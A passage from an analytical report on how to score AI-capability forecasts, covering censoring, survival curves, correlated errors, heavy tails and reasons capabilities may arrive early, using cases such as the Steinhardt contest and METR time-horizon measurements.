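Wu and colleagues also compared the models with a simple rule that always answers with the average publication date of the advances after a model's cutoff. The rule scored much better than any of the models, but a forecaster could not have used it, because nobody can calculate the average until the advances are known. In a separate comparison, people and GPT-4o used the same background material to date 100 AI advances, all of which had also already happened. People were more accurate than GPT-4o.

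CUSP's yes-or-no questions include non-events, because the researchers altered many of the claims into plausible false ones. The models scored close to chance on the yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 answered yes too often, most of the others leaned towards no, and DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced. This is some evidence against a shared tendency to expect slow progress, though an altered claim differs from a real research goal that nobody reached in time.

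The researchers also prepared questions whose answers were not yet known. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any model had predicted. This was a real forecast, but it has the same problem, because questions like this one are answered sooner when progress is fast, and if the score had stalled at 80%, the question would still be open.

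The date errors in CUSP therefore cannot show whether language models underestimate the pace of progress. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect how they selected the advances. A fairer test would include goals that researchers had stated beforehand, whether or not anyone had reached them.

### Scoring early and late arrivals alike

The easiest fix is to score only questions whose deadline has passed. Lehmann found that this removed all the bias from his simulation. But it means setting aside real outcomes for years. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, and under this rule nobody can score them until 2038. Lehmann recommends that forecasters state a separate probability for each year, so analysts can score each year as it ends.

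Surveys can also set one scoring date from the start. The AI Digest survey took forecasts until 20 January 2025 and planned to score them all at the end of the year (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). It therefore scored the software benchmark, where results fell short of the forecast, on the same day as the hacking benchmark, where results exceeded the forecast.

A fixed scoring date has another advantage. When a website scores forecasts as soon as the event happens, a forecaster who prefers points now to points later does best by exaggerating the chance of an early arrival. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out how much. For a Brier score and two periods, the best report is

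G = (p + p₁r) / (1 + p₁r)

where p is the forecaster's true probability that the event happens at all, p₁ is the probability that it happens in the first period, and r is the extra value of points in that period. Suppose a forecaster believes that a capability has a 20% chance of arriving this year and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of next year. If points this year are worth half as much again, r is 0.5 and the best report is 0.6/1.1, or 55%.

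Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in Metaculus tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive. It leads them to publish earlier dates than they really believe, which makes capabilities seem to arrive late. Censoring has the opposite effect on the record, but it distorts only the scoring. Removing questions afterwards does not correct for the incentive, because the forecasts themselves have changed.

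When the deadlines have not passed, an analyst can still compare expected with actual arrivals, as Dillon did. Levermore used this method for the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, adding up rough probabilities that each milestone would have happened by early 2023:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9.4

If the milestones were independent, chance alone would typically move the count by about two in either direction, so the actual count of ten is not surprising. This method uses all the forecasts, including the 22 whose milestones had not arrived, but it gives only a total, not how early or late each capability was.

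### A Kaplan–Meier curve on forecast percentiles

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, a set of methods for waiting times that are only partly observed. Its basic tool, the Kaplan–Meier curve, estimates the share of cases in which the event has not yet happened by a given time. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on predicting such waiting times, describes comparing predictions with Kaplan–Meier estimates as the standard way to check them when some outcomes are missing.

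Forecast times until arrival differ widely between AI capabilities, so it makes little sense to put them on one curve measured in years. Measuring in percentiles of each forecast avoids this problem. If a forecast gives a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and the capability arrives then, it arrived at the 30th percentile. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) shows that accurate forecasts put arrivals at every percentile equally often. The curve for accurate forecasts is therefore a straight line, with 90% of capabilities yet to arrive at the 10th percentile, 50% at the 50th, and so on.

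An analyst can draw the curve for real forecasts in four steps.

1. For each capability that has arrived, find the percentile of its forecast at which it did so.
2. For each one that has not, find the percentile that today's date has reached.
3. Sort all the percentiles. At each arrival, count the forecasts that have got at least that far, including the one that has just ended.
4. Multiply the curve by the share of those forecasts that continue past the arrival.

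A forecast from the 2016 survey illustrates the second step. Researchers gave AI a 10% chance of creating a top-forty song within five years and a 50% chance within ten. Levermore judged that this had not happened after 5.5 years. A straight line between the two answers puts 5.5 years at the 14th percentile, so the calculation counts the milestone as unmet up to that percentile and excludes it after that.

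In an invented set of ten forecasts, four capabilities have arrived, at the 10th, 25th, 40th and 70th percentiles of their forecasts. The other six have not yet arrived, and today's date falls at the 15th, 30th, 30th, 50th, 60th and 80th percentiles of their forecasts.

| Percentile of arrival | Forecasts that got this far | Share that continue | Kaplan–Meier curve | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
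| 10th | 10 | 9/10 | 90% | 90% |
| 25th | 8 | 7/8 | 79% | 75% |
| 40th | 5 | 4/5 | 63% | 60% |
| 70th | 2 | 1/2 | 32% | 30% |

Three of the four arrivals came before their median date, but the curve stays close to the line for accurate forecasts because it also includes how far the other six forecasts have got without an arrival. If capabilities tended to come early, the curve would be well below the line.

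The method assumes that the reason a case is still open has nothing to do with when its event will happen, a condition that *X-CAL* (2021) states formally. This is usually true when a case is open because the analyst stopped collecting data, but it might not be true when people have neglected to resolve a question, since they are more likely to remember to do so after something dramatic has happened.

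The curve also ends at the highest percentile that any forecast has reached. In the example with a ten-year median, every forecast has reached only its 24th percentile after four years, so the curve contains no information about the median. It still covers the very early arrivals, which matter most for a lead-time margin. The method needs forecasts that state several percentiles rather than a single date.

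### Many errors from a few events

Even a correct curve can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the forecast errors aren't independent. ChatGPT met five milestones from the 2022 survey at once, and a new model can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in one day.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If every pair of n errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

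n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. For forty errors with a correlation of 0.2, this is 40/8.8, or about 4.5. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about two. More questions of the same kind hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five when ρ is 0.2. Nobody has estimated this correlation well for AI forecasts, so these values are only illustrations.

Small correlations between questions can also make a result look more significant than it is. Across Dillon's yes-or-no questions, 11 developments occurred instead of the expected 17 or so. This has a 2.5% probability if the questions are independent, but roughly 12% if the correlation between them is only 0.05. Dillon warned that his figure was a lower bound for this reason.

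Measurements can depend on one another too. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026. He selected 62 AI systems and found 71 substantive measurements, such as benchmark results and field experiments. Of these, 52 came from METR's time-horizon tests. Although the measurements came from 16 sources, they were as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 sources of equal size. Costa calculated this figure by squaring each source's share of the measurements, adding the squares to get 0.542, and taking the inverse.

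Tests from one organisation share tasks and methods, so a flaw in them would affect many forecast errors in the same direction. The 71 measurements may still count as more than 1.85 independent ones, since two results from the same organisation can differ in useful ways. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so his percentages do not describe AI research as a whole.

A revised test can have the same effect. METR measured seven systems on both the old and new versions of its time-horizon test. Costa found that when the horizon doubled on the old version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. So the date when AI reaches an eight-hour horizon depends partly on which version is used. If METR changes the test between a forecast and its scoring, the capability may seem to arrive early or late for that reason alone.

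### Which early arrivals remain

The early lean in the Persuasion Tournament's benchmark forecasts remains after the check for censoring. Participants forecast scores for set dates, so a score below their forecasts would have been recorded as reliably as one above them. However, the scores were not independent, which weakens this evidence. The same improvements in language models raised all of them.

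The 2022 survey is harder to judge. Of the 29 milestones still open when researchers answered it, six came early. If researchers had given each of the 29 a 10% chance of arriving so soon, they would have expected about three. The excess may therefore be real, but five of the six early arrivals came from ChatGPT.

The expert panel's errors on LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon were discovered because models reached the forecast values quickly. Not enough time has passed for slower capabilities on the panel's question list to arrive later than forecast by an equally large margin. The forecasts for the end of 2026 will give a fairer comparison if someone scores all of them.

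As with Dillon's seven events, analysts could score the date forecasts for Olympiad gold and the virology test only because the capabilities came early. The tournament's Turing test question and most of the biology thresholds remain open. Planners therefore cannot use these two cases to estimate how often capabilities arrive early. The forecasts were still wrong, though, and a margin has to allow for misses as large as the one on the virology test.

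## Are the largest misses too large for a normal distribution?

Some AI results have landed far outside forecasters' ranges. Most of this evidence shows that the ranges were too narrow, which is a different problem from forecast errors having heavy tails. The best-documented large miss comes from a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up in August 2021.

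### The Steinhardt contest

Steinhardt commissioned the forecasts from Hypermind, a website that pays its users for accurate predictions. Participants predicted the best score of any AI system on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of video recognition, and a test of classifying images altered to fool the system. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person per question. Participants gave a full probability distribution for each score.

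The first results came a year later, and Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared them with the forecasts.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU scores fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been accurate and the four results independent, two or more misses would have happened about 5% of the time. Progress on altered images was slower than forecast, which worried Steinhardt because it suggested safety was falling behind capability.

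Hypermind's software was partly responsible for the misses, because on some questions it limited how wide a distribution participants could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was a 40% chance that without this limit his MMLU interval would have included the result, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the width of their distribution. They gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

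The contest asked for scores on four successive dates, so we can work out how early the MATH result was. The median forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Because a record score never falls, the last forecast implies an even chance that some system would reach 52% by 30 June 2025, which makes that day the median arrival date for 52%. A straight line between the last two forecasts puts the median arrival date for 50.3% at the end of May 2025. Google's Minerva model reached that score on 30 June 2022, about 2.9 years early. The wait was about 0.8 years instead of the expected 3.7, an arrival ratio of just over 0.2.

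Google happened to publish the Minerva result on the day the 2022 forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low. The capability would still have arrived almost three years early. A one-day delay can change the sign of an error in scores, which is another reason to set margins from errors in dates.

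### The 2023 round

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best MATH score that June was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus users, who forecast at the same time, did slightly better.

Hypermind's users could revise their forecasts until mid-August 2022, so they had an extra month of information. The MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. In July, their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt publicly called this too low, because combining the methods of two existing models should already have given about 74%.

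The same MMLU score was therefore unremarkable under Metaculus users' forecasts but nearly impossible under Hypermind users' forecasts. If 2023 had been an extraordinary year, the score should have surprised both groups, so the difference suggests that Hypermind's forecasts were at fault.

Slightly raising the upper end of an interval can roughly halve the estimated chance that the result exceeds it. For the 2024 MATH score, the AI experts in the Persuasion Tournament gave a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's median was almost the same, 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. In August 2023, Metaculus estimated a 15% chance that the result would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed his. Steinhardt thinks most novice forecasters underestimate how wide such an interval has to be.

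### Intervals that cannot all be right

Forecasters can show that they are overconfident before anyone knows the outcome. In late 2024 the researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as how the best system would rank in a programming contest. He asked for 90% intervals, so nine out of ten intervals should contain the true value.

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that the readers' intervals for the programming question were so narrow and so far apart that at least half of them will miss the result, whatever it is, although anyone could have answered "between 0% and 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among readers who expected very fast progress and among those who expected little. The earliest questions are about 2027, so it is not yet known which readers were wrong.

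### Narrow intervals and heavy tails

When a result falls far outside a stated interval, the forecaster may have made the interval too narrow, even though the errors follow a normal distribution. Or the errors may have heavy tails, so that results occasionally fall far outside an interval that is the right width for ordinary cases.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% interval of one year on either side of the forecast date. In a normal distribution, that interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which implies a standard deviation of 0.61 years. If the capability then arrives 2.9 years early, the error is 4.8 standard deviations, and an early error at least that large should happen about once in a million forecasts. But if the forecaster's past errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 years, as in the running example, the same error is only 1.9 standard deviations. The probability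 is then 2.7%, and we don't need heavy tails to explain the error.

The symmetric margin M = zσ uses a σ estimated from past errors, so a forecaster's overconfidence does not affect it. Overconfidence makes margins too short for planners who take σ from the forecaster's own interval, but they can correct for it by widening every interval by the same factor. No single factor corrects for heavy tails, because one that gives the right margin for a 5% risk will give too short a margin for a 1% risk.

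### How many errors would tell them apart?

An analyst can start by dividing each error by the standard deviation that the forecaster's interval implies. These standardised errors have a standard deviation of 1 if the intervals are accurate, and 2 if the intervals are half as wide as they should be. With ten independent, normal errors centred on zero, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect intervals this narrow about nine times in ten.

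Detecting heavy tails requires a measure that does not depend on the width of the intervals, such as the ratio of the 99% quantile to the 75% quantile, both measured from the median. Doubling every error doubles both quantiles and leaves the ratio unchanged. For a normal distribution, the ratio is 2.326/0.674, or about 3.4.

The Student t distribution provides a heavy-tailed comparison. It is a symmetrical bell curve whose tails get heavier as a number called its degrees of freedom gets lower. With four degrees of freedom, the ratio is about 5.1. An analyst would need roughly 300 independent errors to detect this difference 80% of the time, again with a 5% false-alarm rate, and only about three of those errors would lie beyond the 99% quantile.

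On a quantile plot, intervals that are too narrow make the line steeper but leave it straight, while heavy tails bend it at the ends. The evidence for a bend again comes from the few largest errors. The table shows the likely size of the largest early error in a sample, in standard deviations of the distribution the errors come from.

| Number of independent errors | Normal: median size of the largest | Normal: size exceeded in 5% of samples | Student t, four degrees of freedom: median size of the largest |
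|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

With twenty errors, the largest is typically no bigger under heavy tails than under a normal distribution. Even with 200 errors, the largest under heavy tails would exceed the normal distribution's 5% limit only about half the time.

Pooling errors from different forecasters can also create heavy tails. Suppose half the forecasters give intervals of the right width and the other half give intervals a third as wide as they should be. If each group's standardised errors are normal, the pooled errors have a kurtosis of 4.9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A planner who can't tell the two groups apart faces heavy tails, even though overconfidence is the only cause. An analyst with enough data should therefore plot each forecaster's errors separately.

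### A larger sample from technology costs

Samples of this size exist for the costs of older technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper, including transistors, solar modules and many industrial chemicals. For each point in the past, they forecast later costs using only the data available at the time. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

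Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a trend:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where y is the log cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is a normal random shock with standard deviation K. The forecast for τ years ahead extends the average of the last m yearly changes. It goes wrong because this average differs from the true trend and because new shocks accumulate. Together these give the error a standard deviation of

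K √(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond set m to five for most of their tests. The standard deviation is then 1.1K for a forecast one year ahead, 3.2K for five years and 10K for twenty. They divided each error by the standard deviation for its horizon, which let them pool forecasts with different horizons. The arrival ratio serves the same purpose for AI forecasts.

But nobody knows K, so Farmer and Lafond estimated it from the same five yearly changes. Estimating K this way makes the standardised errors look heavy-tailed even if every shock is normal. Sometimes the five changes happen to be similar, so the estimate of K is too small, and dividing by it makes an ordinary error look enormous.

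The exact distribution follows in two steps. Divided by its true standard deviation, the error is a standard normal variable, Z. The estimated variance divided by the true variance is U/(m − 1), where U follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The standardised error is therefore

Z / √(U/(m − 1))

which is the definition of a Student t variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom, provided that Z and U are independent. With five changes there are four degrees of freedom, the same curve as in the table above. One value in a hundred exceeds 3.75 instead of 2.33. An analyst who standardised errors this way would see a bent quantile plot and might wrongly conclude that the shocks had heavy tails.

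A planner who estimates σ from a few past errors should allow for this too, by taking the multiplier from the Student t distribution. If the 1.5 years in the running example came from only ten independent errors, known to centre on zero, the margin for a 5% risk would rise from 2.5 to 2.7 years, and the margin for a 1% risk from 3.5 to 4.1 years.

Farmer and Lafond compared the model with real costs and found that the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. They attributed this to correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, which makes errors accumulate faster, and they chose the strength of the correlation to match the size of the errors. The pooled errors then fitted the Student t curve well. In 16% to 21% of simulations of the model, depending on the measure, the errors deviated more from the curve than the real ones did.

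The simplest version of the model thus gave intervals that were too narrow by a factor of about 1.4, and widening them was enough to fix the problem. Farmer and Lafond also simulated shocks with heavy tails. These shocks mostly increased the errors of short-range forecasts, but the real errors were larger than the simplest model predicted at long range too. They concluded that there was little evidence for heavy tails.

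Neither check was a close test of the largest errors, however. The comparison with the Student t curve measured the distance between whole distributions, and the tails contribute little to that distance. If errors of a certain size happened 1% of the time instead of 0.5%, the curves would differ there by only half a percentage point. The simulated shocks tested how errors grow with the forecast horizon, which is only indirect evidence about the largest errors. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily because they come from just 53 series, although the simulations allowed for this.

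Cost errors also have to be converted into date errors. Solar modules became about 10% cheaper each year, and the typical yearly shock was about 15%, so one such shock moves the date at which modules reach a given price by about a year and a half. At forecast horizons beyond eleven years, costs fell somewhat more slowly than the model predicted, whereas recent progress on AI benchmarks has tended to be faster than forecast.

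### The case for overconfidence and the case for heavy tails

The evidence for overconfidence is strong. It includes Carlini's incompatible intervals, the contest's misses on MATH and MMLU, and the 14 of 16 numerical Metaculus questions whose results fell outside the middle half of the forecast. The 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to Olympiad gold by July 2025 also fits this pattern. A few dozen forecasts are enough to show overconfidence because the intervals were far too narrow and every question provides evidence, whether or not the miss was large.

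The case for heavy tails depends on a few sudden jumps. Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50% in one day. The best score on FrontierMath had been 2%, but *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 24% before the end of 2024, more than early respondents to the AI Digest survey had expected by the end of 2025. A normal distribution suits errors that are the sum of many small, independent shocks, but it fits poorly when a single release can provide years of expected progress. Heavy tails are therefore plausible for AI even if technology costs don't have them.

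But the present record is too small to test this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The few dozen scored date errors for AI capabilities are correlated, so they are probably worth fewer than twenty independent ones, too few to distinguish heavy tails from a normal distribution. A planner can already correct for overconfidence by using past errors instead of forecasters' stated intervals, but should treat the normal multiplier z as an untested assumption, especially for risks of 1% or less.

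## What would make arrival errors lopsided?

Too few forecasts have been scored to show the shape of the errors, but the causes of fast and slow progress give some indication of it. Uncertainty about the speed of progress makes late errors longer than early ones. Very early arrivals will be common only if something else happens, such as a change of method, a single large advance, help from AI in AI research, or a model passing a threshold before anyone tests for it.

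### Distance divided by speed

The wait for a capability is the distance to its threshold divided by the speed of progress:

W = D / v

Both can be measured using METR's time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 software and research tasks, timed skilled professionals on most of them, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

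Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Kwa and colleagues estimated when a model would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time human work. Going from one hour to 167 takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings.

METR (2026) published new measurements of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, close to the earlier estimate, but the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table shows how long it takes to cover the same distance at three of these doubling times.

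| Trend | Days per doubling | Wait for 7.4 doublings | Date, counted from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (first measurements) | 207 | 4.2 years | Spring 2029 |
| Since 2023 (new measurements) | 131 | 2.7 years | Autumn 2027 |
| Since 2024 (new measurements) | 89 | 1.8 years | End of 2026 |

These dates are arithmetic, not forecasts, but changing from the slowest trend to the fastest brings the date forward by 2.4 years. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval only about two years wide, with its early end roughly one year before their central date of mid-2029. The interval allows for the choice of tasks, models and fitting method, but it assumes that the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues warn that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the results apply to real work.

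Later models have been closer to the fast trend. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 207-day trend would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, so the capability came about 13 months early, an arrival ratio of just under 0.5. This measurement is very uncertain because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Even a 5-hour horizon would have been more than four months ahead of the 207-day trend.

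Anthropic's Mythos model has since reached a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the figure covers only software tasks and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success therefore adds 2 to 2.6 doublings to the distance, or 1.1 to 1.5 years at 207 days per doubling. METR also had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates.

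AI may be further behind on real work than benchmark trends suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If a planner's threshold concerns real work, the capability could therefore arrive later than forecast even if the benchmark trend continues exactly.

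### Why uncertain speed makes the late tail longer

Suppose the forecast uses the 207-day trend and gives a wait of 4.2 years. The wait falls by 2.1 years if progress is twice as fast, but grows by 4.2 years if progress is half as fast. A forecaster who thinks these two outcomes are equally likely should expect the late error to be twice as long as the early one.

The difference grows for larger errors. Progress has to be four times as fast as expected for the capability to arrive early by three quarters of the forecast wait, but only 1.75 times slower for it to arrive late by the same amount.

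Suppose the logarithm of the speed is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The median wait would still be 4.2 years, so early and late arrivals would be equally common. But one capability in twenty would arrive at least 2.8 years early, and one in twenty at least 8.9 years late. The mean wait would be 5.3 years, so the mean error would be toward late arrival even though the forecasts are unbiased.

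Errors in distance don't make arrival errors lopsided. If the measured horizons were ten times too long or too short, the distance would grow or shrink by 3.3 doublings. At a fixed speed of 207 days per doubling, that would move the date 1.9 years later or earlier.

### A change of method

Progress can speed up when developers find a better way to train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability. On three of them, including METR's time horizon, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. On the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best.

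*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change after combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. The rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. The method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, so this result is weak evidence on its own. It agrees with the Epoch AI analysis, but the two share some data.

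On the 207-day trend, a jump in capability worth two doublings brings every threshold forward by 1.1 years, which matters most for thresholds that were already close. If the trend instead becomes twice as fast, the wait for every threshold halves, so the errors in years are largest for distant thresholds.

A forecaster's errors can be lopsided if a new method might speed up progress, because the record then mixes arrivals at two speeds. Suppose the forecaster extends the 207-day trend, but there is a 20% chance that a new method immediately shortens the doubling time to 89 days. The capability then has an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of arriving 2.4 years early. The errors have a skewness of 1.5 towards early arrival.

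However, a very small chance of a slowdown hides this. If we add a 1.5% chance that the speed halves, the skewness falls to zero, because cubing gives an error of 4.2 years so much weight. The chance of arriving 2.4 years early is still 20%. A planner should therefore examine the early errors separately, since the overall skewness can be near zero even when the risk of early arrival is serious.

### A few large steps

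Capabilities can also arrive early by luck if progress depends on a few large advances. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the size of the advances matters. In their model, AI systems do AI research, and improvements come one at a time after random waits. Each improvement multiplies capability by a fixed factor and shortens the expected wait for the next. Capability initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

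Because the waits keep shrinking, capability in the model becomes infinite after a finite time. Li and colleagues calculate the distribution of that time, in months:

| Size of each improvement | Mean | 5% quantile | 95% quantile | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 14% |
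| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 | 57.0 | 20% |

Hundreds of short and long waits average out when each improvement is 1%. With tenfold improvements, the first wait alone takes 15 of the 25 months on average, so the arrival date depends mostly on when one advance happens. Large steps lengthen both tails of the distribution of arrival dates, but they lengthen the late tail more.

Li and colleagues say that these are not forecasts. The infinite point marks where the model breaks down, and it does not correspond to any particular capability threshold. The model assumes that improvements are independent, that none makes AI worse, and that research never runs short of computing power or data. Nobody has measured the typical size of an improvement, and the chances in the last column depend partly on how Li and colleagues matched the starting speeds.

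The chance of a very early arrival depends on how many steps remain. Suppose a capability needs one more breakthrough, which has a constant chance of happening at any time and a median date five years away. The chance that it comes within the first six months is 6.7%. If the capability needs two such breakthroughs in sequence and the median is still five years, the chance falls to 1.3%, because both have to come quickly. With three, it is 0.3%. A planner should therefore worry most about capabilities that seem to need only one more breakthrough.

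### Help from AI in AI research

Feedback from AI-assisted research makes a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time increasingly wrong as the threshold gets further away. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes 207 days and each later one takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. Li and colleagues use this ratio for software improvements, following an earlier working paper, so applying it to time horizons is only an illustration. The 7.4 doublings would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2. Twice as many doublings would take 2.3 years instead of 8.4, so the threshold would be reached about six years earlier than forecast.

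Feedback can also be weaker than expected. In the model, it leads to an explosion only if the returns to extra research effort outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution, based on one published estimate, that gives a 74% chance that the returns are high enough. In those cases the median wait is 17 months, but 15% of waits exceed five years and 7% exceed ten, because feedback that is barely strong enough takes very long to build up. The late tail is so heavy that the mean wait is infinite. They also show that, in a version of the model, any fixed delay before new improvements start to help with research prevents an explosion, although growth can still accelerate.

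There is some evidence that feedback has already begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's unpublished data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after weighing other uncertainties, put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. At those speeds, a year's progress at the earlier rate would take four to nine months.

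Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to score, which could exaggerate the gain, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The acceleration could have been a single jump instead. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, in spring 2026, that Mythos's results might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not sustain. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos, but the scores of unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more likely. Zvi adds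 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Thresholds passed before anyone tests for them

In the most extreme early errors, the capability already exists when the forecast is made. Forecasters in the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers gave future dates for three milestones that AI had already reached, even though the results were public. With dangerous capabilities, the developer may not have run the right test, or may not have published the result.

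METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined a later report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A forecaster who predicted in September when that threshold would be crossed could have been predicting something that had happened two months earlier.

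Release dates add to the problem. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A forecaster who sees only public models will record a capability as arriving later than it did.

Tests that are too easy make unnoticed crossings more likely, because when a model solves most of the tasks, the results show only that its limit is somewhere higher. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, with a central estimate of 12 hours, so the uncertainty is lopsided towards early arrival. If the true horizon was 66 hours, the model was 2.5 doublings closer to any higher threshold than the central estimate implied. If it was 5 hours, the model was only 1.3 doublings further away. At 131 days per doubling, this uncertainty alone could make the date about eleven months early or five months late.

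### How early can a capability be?

If a capability does not exist yet, its earliness E cannot exceed the forecast horizon H, so the early tail, measured in years, has a limit for any one horizon. The error on the virology test could exceed five years only because the median forecast horizon was even longer.

Pooling errors from different horizons can hide this limit. Suppose ten forecasts look one year ahead and one looks ten years ahead, and every capability arrives after 30% of the forecast wait. Ten of the errors are then 0.7 years and the other is 7 years. The forecaster made the same proportional mistake every time, but the seven-year error looks like evidence of a heavy tail.

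Dividing each wait by its forecast removes this effect, because the arrival ratio r is 0.3 in all eleven cases. The ratio still has a limit at zero, so to get a scale on which early errors have no limit we have to take its logarithm:

y = −ln(r)

The minus sign makes early errors positive. To return to years, we use

E = H(1 − e^(−y))

For a five-year forecast, the scales compare as follows.

| Actual wait | Arrival ratio r | Earliness E in years | Log error y |
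|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4 | −15 | −1.4 |
| 10 years | 2 | −5 | −0.7 |
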